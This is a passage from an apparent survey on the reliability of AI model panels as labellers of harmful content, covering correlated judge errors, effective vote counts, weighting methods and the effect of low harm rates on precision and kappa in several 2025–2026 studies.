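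To test the order, three annotators each compared 500 pairs of items, including images, and chose the riskier item or called a tie. When the two items had different levels, the annotators matched the dataset's order 71.0% of the time, called a tie 18.2% of the time and reversed the order 10.8% of the time. The paper emphasizes the "non-reversal" rate of 89.2%, which counts ties as successes. This measure is lenient, because an annotator who called every pair a tie would score 100%. Without the ties, agreement with the dataset's order was 87%, which is still good. With ties included, the annotators matched the order on 80.2% of pairs at least two levels apart and 61.8% of pairs one level apart. When both items had the same level, they called a tie 67.6% of the time.

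The disputed items were also valuable for training. The researchers trained one set of filters only on the two unanimous levels, which is close to what would remain after discarding items on which the models disagree, and another set on all five levels. On 11 outside tests, the filters trained on the unanimous items had an average F1 score of about 68, and the others about 78. The gap was similar for small and large filters. Some of the gap may be due to the unanimous set having fewer examples, and only two of the 11 tests used images alone. Still, this result is the most direct evidence in either study that discarding disputed items can make a filter worse.

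The images in the dataset have the same five levels, but the level names are misleading for images. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o assigned the levels directly, and the researchers kept only the images on which the two models agreed. An image labelled "safe-leaning disputed" is therefore one that both models placed at that level, and the images they disagreed about are missing. If the researchers had kept those images and recorded each model's answer separately, users could have decided what to do with them.

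## Nine judges worth about two: why shared errors weaken a vote

Majority votes and agreement filters both rely on the judges making different mistakes. If one of three judges takes a film prop for a real gun, the other two can outvote it. If all three make that mistake, the image gets a unanimous wrong label, and an agreement filter keeps it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of shared mistakes on a panel of nine language models from seven companies. Their votes carried about as much information as those of two independent judges. The questions were about text, but the method works for any panel whose labels can be compared with human ones.

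### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. Suppose that each judge answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, that p is above one half, and that the judges err independently. The majority's accuracy then rises with every two judges added and approaches 100%. With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability

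p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.614 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.325, so their majority vote is right 93.9% of the time. Five such judges would reach 97.3%, and nine would reach 99.4%.

Majority voting lowers accuracy when judges are right less than half the time. This can happen within one category even if the judges are good overall. GPT-4-Turbo recognized only 44% of the physical harms in the MetaHarm videos, and a majority vote of three independent judges with that recall would find 41%.

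Independence is the harder condition to meet. Given an image's true label, knowing that one judge got it wrong must not make it more likely that another did. Models trained on much the same web pages probably don't meet this condition, and a blurry picture may mislead several judges whatever their training. If nine judges are each 85% accurate but are all wrong on exactly the same images, their majority vote is no more accurate than a single judge.

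### Counting effective votes

Kohli measured the overlap between two judges' errors with the phi coefficient (φ), which is the ordinary correlation between "judge A is wrong" and "judge B is wrong". Suppose that A is wrong on 60 of 500 images, B on 50, and both on 25. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on only about six. Phi is

φ = (0.05 − 0.12 × 0.10) / √(0.12 × 0.88 × 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.39,

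where 0.05 is the share of images on which both are wrong. A φ of 0 means unrelated errors, and 1 means that the judges are wrong on exactly the same images.

To turn φ into a number of votes, score each judge 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let v be the variance of that score. The average of k judges' scores is the share of the panel that is wrong. Its variance comes from k variances and k(k − 1) covariances of size φv, divided by k²:

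(kv + k(k − 1)φv) / k² = v(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

For n independent judges the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The formula comes from survey sampling, where ten interviews in one household tell a pollster less than ten interviews in separate households.

On Kohli's main dataset, the average correlation (φ) over all 36 pairs of judges was 0.391. At that correlation, nine judges count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges, and three count as 1.68. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

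The effective number describes how much the share of judges who are wrong varies from image to image, but it doesn't determine the vote's accuracy. Three judges could each be wrong on 150 of 1,000 images, with any two of them wrong together on 75, which gives a φ of 0.41 and an n_eff of about 1.6. If all three are wrong on the same 75 images, and each is also wrong alone on another 75, the majority is wrong on 75 images and is 92.5% accurate. If each pair instead shares a different set of 75, the majority is wrong on 225 images and is 77.5% accurate, which is less than any one judge's 85%.

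*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) points out that correlations between pairs of models can't show how often all the models fail together. That frequency limits every method that picks one of the models' answers. On a set of mathematics problems, 17 models all failed on 5.2% of the questions, so no way of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. On graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right on each of the 130 questions examined. A group should therefore measure the vote's accuracy directly and use n_eff to help explain it.

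### Nine models and 100 people per question

Kohli gave the nine judges 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two explanations. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

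Kohli estimated what independent judges would have scored by simulating their votes. He first measured how often each model confused one label with another, separately for questions with low, medium and high disagreement among people. The simulation then drew each judge's votes independently at those rates. The estimate therefore partly accounts for questions that everyone finds hard.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Estimate for independent judges |
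|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The panel fell short of the estimate by 22 points on MNLI, 14 on SNLI and about 8 on AlphaNLI. It beat its best member only on MNLI, by two questions in 1,000. In a fourth test, which involved choosing the better of two chatbot responses, the panel scored 92.7% and the best judge scored 95.5%.

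Voting still has some value. The nine judges' average accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, so the vote was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. The best judge also differed between datasets (Qwen3-32B on MNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI), and identifying it required human labels. A vote gives researchers some protection against picking a poor judge. But if they have a validation sample, they can find the best judge, which in these tests did at least as well alone as the vote of all nine.

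A larger panel can be slightly worse. On MNLI, accuracy rose when Kohli removed any one of six judges. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o. Most of these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

### Different companies, similar errors

Choosing judges from different companies reduced shared errors only slightly on MNLI, where pairs from the same company had a φ of about 0.44 and pairs from different companies had 0.39. The three pairs with the highest φ all combined judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest (0.60). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, those seven had fewer effective votes than all nine (1.93 compared with 2.18), apparently because the best judges tend to fail on the same hard questions. SafeAtlas-VL's use of two OpenAI models may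 therefore be a smaller weakness than it looks, although the gap in φ between same-company and different-company pairs was larger on the chatbot responses, at 0.11.

Changing the prompt made little difference either. Kohli reworded it, reversed the order of the labels and raised the temperature to 0.5, and n_eff stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered n_eff to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

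All nine judges missed the most common human answer on 51 of the MNLI questions. Independent judges would be expected to do so on fewer than one. On 22 of those 51, however, fewer than half of the people had chosen that answer, so the judges may have sided with a large minority rather than made a clear error. Ambiguity doesn't explain all the shared errors, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed. The judges also shared a bias, since all or most of them wrongly labeled 26 of the 51 questions as contradictions.

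People share errors too. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators are worth between four and six independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the models. For this estimate, Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 for each question, which ignores any bias that a person carries from one question to the next, so real panels of ten may be worth less.

### What a unanimous vote is worth

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI questions, and they were right on 290 of those, or 90.9%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, so unanimity was a useful sign that a label was correct. But 29 of the unanimous labels were wrong, an error rate of 9.1%, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous questions.

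This matters for datasets such as SafeVision, which kept an image only if four models confirmed its category. If four judges each independently confirmed 10% of incorrect labels, only one incorrect label in 10,000 would get through. If they all made the same mistakes, one in ten would. Users of a dataset can't tell from the number of judges which of these is closer to the truth, so people have to check a sample of the unanimous images too.

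### Weighting the votes

A plain vote counts a weak judge as much as a strong one, so an obvious remedy is to give better judges more weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to do this without human labels. Their method starts by assuming the majority answers are correct, then calculates how often each judge gives each label when the assumed label is violence, hate and so on. It uses these rates to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, then repeats both steps with the updated answers until the results barely change.

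The simplest case is a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand and each judge is as accurate when the answer is yes as when it is no. A judge with accuracy p then gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.94 for a judge who is right 95% of the time and 0.85 for one who is right 70% of the time. The first judge can therefore outvote three of the second kind, whose weights add up to 2.54.

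The method assumes that judges' errors are independent among images with the same true label. When judges share an error, the method counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Suppose that three of five judges label every bandaged wrist as self-harm. The method treats their answer as correct, rates the three as reliable on self-harm, and gives less weight to the two judges who were right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of methods that estimate accuracy from agreement. It adds that checking for contradictions in the models' answers doesn't solve the problem, because a mistake that the models make consistently produces no contradiction.

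In Kohli's tests, the Dawid-Skene method scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly below the plain vote's 72.0%, and made almost no difference on SNLI or the chatbot responses. On AlphaNLI it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap between the plain vote and a vote of independent judges. This was the best result from any method with stable results. Weighting judges by their accuracy against human labels gained at most 0.2 points. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with overlapping errors, closed 21% of the gap on the chatbot responses but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI by 2.5 points. The gains from weighting in OutSafe-Bench were also small and inconsistent.

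### When judges choose the same wrong answer

With more than two labels, shared errors can also weaken a vote by concentrating the wrong votes on one category. Suppose four of nine judges choose the right category for an image. That category still gets the most votes if the other five judges are split over several wrong categories, but it loses if all five choose the same wrong one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

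Errors coincided more often between models from the same company and between models with the same architecture. They also coincided more often between accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and architecture. This is a problem for anyone building a panel, because the most accurate models are the ones they would most like to include. One possible reason is that the questions strong models still get wrong have a particularly tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

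This measure is useless for a question with only two answers, such as harmful or harmless, because two judges who are both wrong must have given the same answer. For such questions, all that matters is how often both are wrong together, which φ captures. The 60% figure is more relevant to the choice among harm categories.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. A filter scored against a model panel's labels could likewise be overrated if it repeats the panel's mistakes. This may be another reason the three models that voted in MAVEN scored highest against its labels.

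*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an extreme example of shared errors. It tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but on some of them too few models were right to win the vote.

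### Votes on harmful election posts

USE24-XD, an election dataset by Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, allows a similar comparison on harmful content, although the content is text. The researchers calculated the kappa between each of six models and the majority vote of three crowdworkers, then did the same for votes among three models. Their table gives the same single-model figures for sensationalism and satire, which is probably a mistake, so only the other three categories are usable.

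| Category | Average of six models | Best single model | Three-model votes, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Speculation | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

In each category, the votes did a little better than the average model but never better than the best one. A particular trio can do better than these averages. The best trio on conspiracy reached 0.65, but the researchers found it by trying the possible trios on the same posts. Votes among five models agreed with the crowdworkers slightly less than votes among three.

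Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues conclude that voting across different models surpasses single-model performance, but their figures show only that it beats a typical single model. The best single model for speculation was the small version of Llama 3.1, the smallest of the six, which would have been hard to guess in advance. That difficulty is a fair argument for voting when there are no human labels to help choose a model.

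The differences are also small for a sample of 1,000 posts, and the reference labels were noisy because the crowdworkers often disagreed. Errors in the reference labels lower every model's score and can hide a real advantage of the vote. The models agreed with each other more than their vote agreed with the crowdworkers (0.75 versus 0.62 on conspiracy), a pattern that also appeared in Multi2AV-Safety.

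### Two tests in which judges had the answer

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small language models as judges of whether answers to mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions were correct. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and another model's solution. The researchers tried all ten possible juries of three from the five best judges. The best jury scored 89.61% and the best single judge 89.55%. With almost 65,000 judgements, the standard error was about 0.12 percentage points, so a gain of 0.06 points could easily be chance. If the members of that jury had been just as accurate but had made their errors independently, their majority vote would have scored about 97%.

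Laddha and colleagues attribute the missing gain to shared errors but don't report a measured correlation. The choice of judges may have contributed to the overlap in their errors. All five came from two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen 3, so every jury had at least two members from the same family.

Mistakes in the reference labels may be another cause. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, six judges with between 4 and 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% when they could reason first. The judges were given the correct answers, so it would be odd for such different models to fail on the same fifth of the questions. A program produced the reference labels by extracting each solution's final answer, and Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that it can make errors. When an extraction error makes a label wrong, every judge that grades the solution correctly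 is marked wrong, and voting cannot fix this.

In another study, voting clearly helped. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, asked multimodal models questions about pictures and had 11 open models judge whether the final answers were correct. Two annotators separately labelled 400 of these conversations without seeing the judges' votes, and settled their few disagreements by discussion. The majority of the 11 judges matched the human labels on 96.0% of the conversations (kappa 0.92). The best single judge matched them on 92.5%, or 14 fewer conversations. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because it was picked for having the highest score on those same conversations.

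The task probably explains much of the success. The judges received a reference answer and were told to treat it as correct by definition, so they only had to decide whether two short answers meant the same thing. This removed the chance that they would all misread the picture in the same way. The remaining errors were largely specific to each judge. The strictest judge marked 40% of the answers correct and the most lenient 72%, although all of them graded the same conversations. Every judge also favoured its own answers, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. A majority vote of 11 judges can cancel out much of this individual error.

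A reference answer isn't enough by itself, however, since the judges in *SLMJURY* also had one and gained nothing. Those juries were smaller, and their judges were similar in accuracy and origin. The panel of 11 included more model families and had more individual bias to remove.

When the 11 judges were unanimous, they matched the human labels on 110 of 111 conversations (99.1%). Kohli's nine judges matched them on 90.9% of items when unanimous. The two panels had different tasks, so the accuracy of a unanimous vote in one study can't be assumed to apply in another. Labelling harmful images is more like Kohli's task, because the judges have to apply a definition themselves, with no reference answer to compare with.

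### Measuring the overlap on harmful images

No published study seems to have measured how strongly the errors of multimodal judges correlate on harmful images. Indirect evidence, such as the caffeine video that all six models in the brand-safety study misclassified, doesn't give a value for this correlation, φ. It may be high for harms that depend on a small detail that every judge overlooks, such as a hate symbol in the background.

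A group with a validation sample can estimate n_eff from each judge's label and a human label for the same images. Kohli's estimate stabilized after 200 to 300 questions, but those judges were wrong on about a third of them. Judges that are wrong on 10% of images would make only 20 to 30 errors each in a sample of that size, so a reliable estimate would need more images.

Kohli recommends treating a panel's results with caution if n_eff is less than half the number of judges. This rule is too lenient for small panels. When φ is 0.391, n_eff is 24% of the number of judges for a panel of nine but 56% for a panel of three, so the smaller panel passes even though its judges' errors overlap just as much.

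Reducing the overlap would help more than adding judges. If φ fell from 0.39 to 0.20, nine judges would count as 3.5 instead of 2.2. It is less clear how to reduce it. Kohli tested new prompts but always gave every judge the same one. In the seven-judge panel of Jeon and colleagues, two copies of the same model with different instructions hardly agreed, so instructions can make judges disagree. But if the judges disagree because they are applying different definitions of harm, the majority answer may not match any of those definitions.

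φ is also worth calculating separately for harmful and harmless images. Suppose that half of the images are harmful, and that every judge misses 40% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Even if the judges err independently within each group, φ for the whole sample is 0.18, because they all make more errors on harmful images. A vote among three such judges would miss 35% of the harmful images, and larger panels would miss fewer. If φ is high among the harmful images alone, the judges are missing the same ones, and adding more judges like them would recover few of them.

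## Multi2AV-Safety: a model vote set aside in favour of expert labels

*Multi2AV-Safety* has two sets of labels for the same 32,592 video clips, one from three multimodal models and one from three human experts. Four AI video generators made the clips, with sound, from requests designed to produce harmful material. The researchers took a majority vote of the models, judged it unreliable, and based their published results on the experts' labels.

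The judges were Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. All three gave the same answer on 62.29% of the clips. Any two of them agreed on between 72% and 77%, which implies a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.50. They also differed in how readily they called a clip harmful:

| Generator | Qwen | Gemini | Doubao | Majority vote | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 62.6% | 43.2% | 55.2% | 54.7% | 91.7% |
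| daVinci-MagiHuman | 64.6% | 47.2% | 51.8% | 54.4% | 78.8% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 58.0% | 36.0% | 46.3% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Seedance2 | 48.6% | 28.5% | 41.2% | 40.1% | 51.9% |
| All clips | 58.5% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 49.0% | 75.6% |

The experts called far more clips harmful than any of the judges did. The paper doesn't report how often the vote matched the experts, but in the table the experts labelled 75.6% of the clips harmful and the vote labelled 49.0%. Even if the experts agreed with every "harmful" vote, the two sets of labels would differ on 26.6% of the clips. The vote's accuracy was therefore at most 73.4%, its kappa at most 0.47, and its recall at most 65%.

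Using the vote would also have changed the study's findings. LTX-2 produced harmful clips clearly more often than daVinci-MagiHuman according to the experts' labels, but equally often according to the vote.

### Why low agreement wasn't enough

The researchers give two reasons for dropping the vote: the judges were often split, and people who inspected the results found harm that the judges had missed. The first reason is weak by itself. By Condorcet's theorem, a vote of three independent judges who are each right 85% of the time is right 94% of the time. But such judges would be unanimous on only

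0.85³ + 0.15³ = 62%

of the clips, almost exactly the figure here. A unanimity rate of 62% is thus compatible with an excellent panel as well as a poor one.

The inspection is better evidence because it shows that the judges were wrong. They had missed harm that sound and picture conveyed together, as well as harmful text and symbols within the frames. The paper doesn't report how many clips people inspected or how common each mistake was, but the gap between the vote and the experts suggests that the errors were common.

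Some of these errors were unanimous. The published percentages imply that all three judges called about 10,650 clips harmless, but the experts called only 7,956 harmless. So at least 2,690 of the clips that all three judges called harmless, about a quarter, were harmful according to the experts. For LTX-2, the share was at least two-thirds. An agreement filter like SafeVision's would have kept these clips with the wrong label. Sending people only the clips with split votes, as Pan and colleagues did for Omni-SafetyBench, would also have missed them.

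### What the experts were asked

Each of the three experts had at least four years of experience in AI safety research. Their training also covered how to interpret sound and picture, both separately and together, and they judged each clip as a whole.

The experts saw a description of the scenario that the request was meant to produce, along with its harm category. They labelled a clip harmful only if it showed harm in that category and conveyed the essential meaning of the scenario. A related object in the background, an ambiguous gesture or a suggestive atmosphere didn't count. A clip labelled "safe" could therefore still contain some other harm.

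The experts were unanimous on 96.26% of the clips, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.933, and split two to one on only 1,218. Part of this agreement probably comes from the procedure, since all three had the same training. The description also made the task easier and may have biased them towards answering yes, as a proposed label can in an audit.

They evidently didn't approve everything, though, since they called 48% of the Seedance2 clips harmless. They were unanimous on 96.75% of that generator's clips, slightly more than for the other three generators.

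The narrow question doesn't easily explain why the experts found more harm than the models. A clip had to match a particular scenario to count as harmful, which should have lowered the experts' total compared with a general question about harm. But the scenario description also told the experts what to look for, and the paper doesn't give the models' prompt, so it is unclear whether they had the description too. People who label images found online have no such description. Without one, experts would probably also have missed some of this harm, so the models may have found less partly because they had less information.

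A high kappa among experts also doesn't show whether another group of people would apply the same standard. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one model's scores for 1,600 text summaries with ratings from two groups. The scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both groups' combined ratings were reliable, so checking agreement within either group would not have revealed that they were judging different things. Likewise, the kappa of 0.933 for Multi2AV-Safety shows only that its three experts applied their rule consistently.

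Labelling every clip by hand was practical because the clips last only five or six seconds, so each expert can watch them all once in about 48 hours. A group with half a million images could label only a sample by hand.

The researchers did keep model labels for some of the data they used to train a safety filter. One model labelled the separate parts and the combined meaning of 9,329 inputs, and a second model checked the labels. Experts then audited 10% of the labels and agreed with 95.4% of those they checked. Because the audit wasn't blind, this figure doesn't show that the models did better on this task than on the clips.

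### Harm that depends on a combination

Still images can also combine harmless parts into something harmful. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of image sequences in which each picture is harmless by itself. One example shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, which together suggest a suicide by overdose.

The group first had three models label the sequences and accepted a label only when all three agreed. The models disagreed on many sequences, so the group recruited four PhD-level annotators with backgrounds in computer science and AI. Two of them reviewed each sequence independently, looking at each picture separately before judging the whole sequence. They settled disagreements by discussing them with the researchers, who revised or removed any sequence that remained ambiguous.

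The same three models then took a test of 287 unsafe and 287 safe sequences:

| | Unsafe sequences recognized | Safe sequences recognized | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.3% | 80.7% |

The models were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. GPT-5.4 missed a quarter of the unsafe sequences, while Claude flagged a third of the safe ones as unsafe. All three models could have been right on at most 75.6% of the unsafe sequences and 67.3% of the safe ones, or about 71% overall. A majority vote might have been much more accurate, since the models erred in different directions, but the paper doesn't report one.

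Claude's accuracy also depended on the input format. When Lv and colleagues pasted each sequence into a single picture, Claude's recognition of unsafe sequences fell from 94% to 64%, and its recognition of safe ones rose from 67% to 91%. A group that changes how it sends images to a judge may need to check that judge again.

Text printed on a picture creates a similar problem. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026) put harmful and harmless captions on the same generated images. One picture shows banknotes coming out of a machine, with the caption "look like a million bucks". The annotators read the picture and caption together as a reference to counterfeiting. A model described the machine, the banknotes and the idiom correctly, but labelled the image harmless because it treated the caption as an ordinary compliment.

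The researchers scored seven models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless images. With a plain prompt, six open models scored between 46 and 67, and GPT-5.5 scored 81. Random guessing would score 50. Asking the models to describe the picture and text separately before combining them raised the open models' scores by 17.5 points on average but lowered GPT-5.5's by 3.4. The best prompt for one model in a majority vote may therefore work poorly for another.

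The open models' main fault here was flagging harmless combinations, whereas the panel in *Multi2AV-Safety* missed harmful ones. In both cases, the models failed to identify what the combination meant. Saha and colleagues also tested pairs of images that differed only in the caption, one harmful and one harmless. At best, a model labelled both images correctly in 35% of pairs.

These mistakes often happen even when the model has recognized what is in the picture. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026), three models judged whether images were safe and answered questions about what the images showed. In 61 of the 78 cases where a model called an unsafe image safe, it answered the question about the content correctly. A group that tests its judge models by asking them to describe images could therefore overestimate how well they will label harm.

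### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

In *Multi2AV-Safety*, the researchers could see from the judges' disagreement that the vote might be unreliable. But a panel of models can also agree fairly well and still differ from people. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, a study of the cultural values that AI-generated images convey. A picture of a classroom, for example, might suggest hierarchy if the pupils wait for permission to speak, or equality if the teacher leans in to listen to one of them.

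In one test, three people and three models compared 60 pairs of images. Two different generators made the images in each pair from the same prompt. The people and models judged which image expressed a certain value more strongly, answering left, right or "about the same". Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its answer counted only if it was the same both times.

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
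|---|---|---|
| Person with person | 54% | 0.30 |
| Model with model | 74% | 0.55 |
| Best single model with human majority | 50% | 0.30 |
| Model majority with human majority | 38% | 0.15 |

The models agreed with each other more than the people did, but their majority vote matched the human majority on only 23 of the 60 pairs. Most of the mismatches involved the answer "about the same", which was the human majority for 30 pairs and the model majority for only five. The two majorities matched on 22 of the 30 pairs where people preferred one image, but on only one of the 30 that people considered equal.

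The models mostly recognized which image expressed a value more strongly when people saw a difference, but they also found differences where people saw none. Because the models shared this tendency, voting couldn't correct it. If model judges rated the severity of harmful images the same way, they might consistently rank one image as worse than another when people consider them equally bad.

The test used only 60 pairs and wasn't about harm. The margin of error for the 38% is about 12 percentage points, so the best single model's lead over the vote could be luck. The people also agreed with each other only modestly, so their majority is a noisy reference. Neither the small sample nor the modest agreement explains why the models answered "about the same" so much less often.

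Legal analysis is a similar example. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three models and three senior law students assess a model's reasoning about 22 human rights cases. The model judges agreed with each other but only weakly with the students, and the researchers concluded that the models were reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

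Agreement within a panel, whether high or low, therefore can't replace a human check. That check also has to cover the question the dataset is meant to answer. When Lyu and colleagues asked the same three models only whether a value was present in an image, the vote matched the human majority on 84.2% of judgements, with a kappa of 0.65. The people were reviewing evidence that the models had proposed, which helped agreement. Even so, the vote found only 187 of the 286 values that people saw, with 15 false alarms.

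The ranking of the judges also changed. Of the three models, Gemini agreed most with people on which image expressed a value more strongly (0.30) but least on whether a value was present (0.42, compared with 0.60 and 0.68 for the other two). A group that has checked its panel only on whether images are harmful can't assume that the panel, or its best judge, will also be reliable on how harmful they are.

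## ModerationBench: the same labels when harmful posts are rare

The experts labelled about three-quarters of the Multi2AV-Safety clips harmful, and the students labelled 82% of the MetaHarm videos harmful. Most posts on a social media platform are harmless. A labeller that does well on a mostly harmful collection can be wrong about most of the platform posts it labels harmful, because it has so many more harmless posts to label.

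In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested models on both kinds of collection. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts combining text and images from Bluesky, a social media platform that makes its posts and moderation labels public. They tested each model without combining the answers in a vote, but having few harmful posts affects the figures for a panel in the same way.

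### Four sets of posts

Each of the benchmark's four sets has 1,000 posts. The random set is a random sample of posts made between March and December 2025. The moderated set has posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, spread evenly over nine categories such as pornography, self-harm and threats. The near-moderated set has posts that closely resemble the moderated ones but had not been labelled by the service. The safe set has posts from verified organisations such as news media and universities.

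Two researchers independently labelled every post, using Bluesky's definitions and a codebook they had written after a trial on 100 posts. A third resolved any disagreements that remained after discussion. None of the three served as an expert moderator for the study, and they judged each post without seeing the surrounding conversation. They labelled 83.7% of the moderated posts harmful, along with 34.6% of the near-moderated posts, 2.7% of the random posts and none of the safe posts.

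The two had a kappa of 0.813 over all 4,000 posts, but they agreed less well within each set. They disagreed on 163 moderated posts, 120 near-moderated ones and 31 random ones. If the final labels kept every label they agreed on, kappa was at most 0.57 for the moderated posts, 0.76 for the near-moderated ones and 0.62 for the random ones. Kappa is higher for the combined sets because they contain many easy contrasts, such as between a university's announcement and a pornographic picture. The two disagreed on more random posts (31) than were labelled harmful in the end (27).

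### What the models scored

The models received Bluesky's category definitions, its community guidelines and detailed rules for applying the labels. The table gives precision and recall for the four models the researchers compared most closely and for Bluesky's service.

| | Random: precision | Random: recall | Near-moderated: precision | Near-moderated: recall | Moderated: precision | Moderated: recall |
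|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Bluesky's service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

None of the four models flagged a safe post. Bluesky's service has a recall of 1 on the moderated posts and 0 on the near-moderated ones because the researchers used its labels to choose both sets. Only the random set allows a fair comparison with the service, and Gemini found far more of the harmful posts there than the service did.

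The recall figures for the random set are consistent with a total of 24 harmful posts, and an appendix gives the harm rate as 2.4%, slightly below the 2.7% in the main text. If there were 24, Gemini found 16 of them and Bluesky's service found three. With so few harmful posts, the 95% interval for Gemini's recall runs from about 47% to 82%.

On the moderated posts, all four models had an F1 score of 0.92, but labeling every post harmful would have scored 0.91. Shieldstral, a small safety filter, also scored 0.91 on these posts. On the random posts, it scored 0.13 because it flagged a third of them, while Gemini scored 0.60. Testing only on the moderated posts would have made the two seem about equally good.

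The published figures also allow a rough calculation of how often Gemini flagged harmless posts, and of its accuracy and kappa:

| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Random | Near-moderated | Moderated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts flagged | 1.3% | 12% | 68% |
| F1 score | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 88% | 86% |
| Kappa | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.37 |

Gemini had its best F1 score and its worst kappa on the same set. It also flagged about two-thirds of the harmless posts in the moderated set. Bluesky's service had labelled these posts but the researchers considered them harmless, so they were probably much closer to the borderline than ordinary posts. The sets therefore differ in how common harm is and in how hard the harmless posts are to classify.

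### One labeller at two harm rates

To see the effect of the harm rate alone, take a labeller that always catches 90% of harmful items and clears 95% of harmless ones. If half of 100,000 items are harmful, the result is:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45,000 | 2,500 | 47,500 |
| Cleared | 5,000 | 47,500 | 52,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

If 2.7% are harmful, as in Bluesky's random posts, it is:

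| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,430 | 4,865 | 7,295 |
| Cleared | 270 | 92,435 | 92,705 |
| Total | 2,700 | 97,300 | 100,000 |

Accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94.9%, because most items are now harmless and the labeller is better at those. Precision falls from 94.7% to 33.3%, so two of every three flagged items are harmless. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, falls from 0.85 to 0.47. Chance agreement is now very high, since the labeller and the reference both call most items harmless:

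p_e = 0.073 × 0.027 + 0.927 × 0.973 = 0.904

κ = (0.949 − 0.904) / (1 − 0.904) = 0.47.

The same calculation for other harm rates gives:

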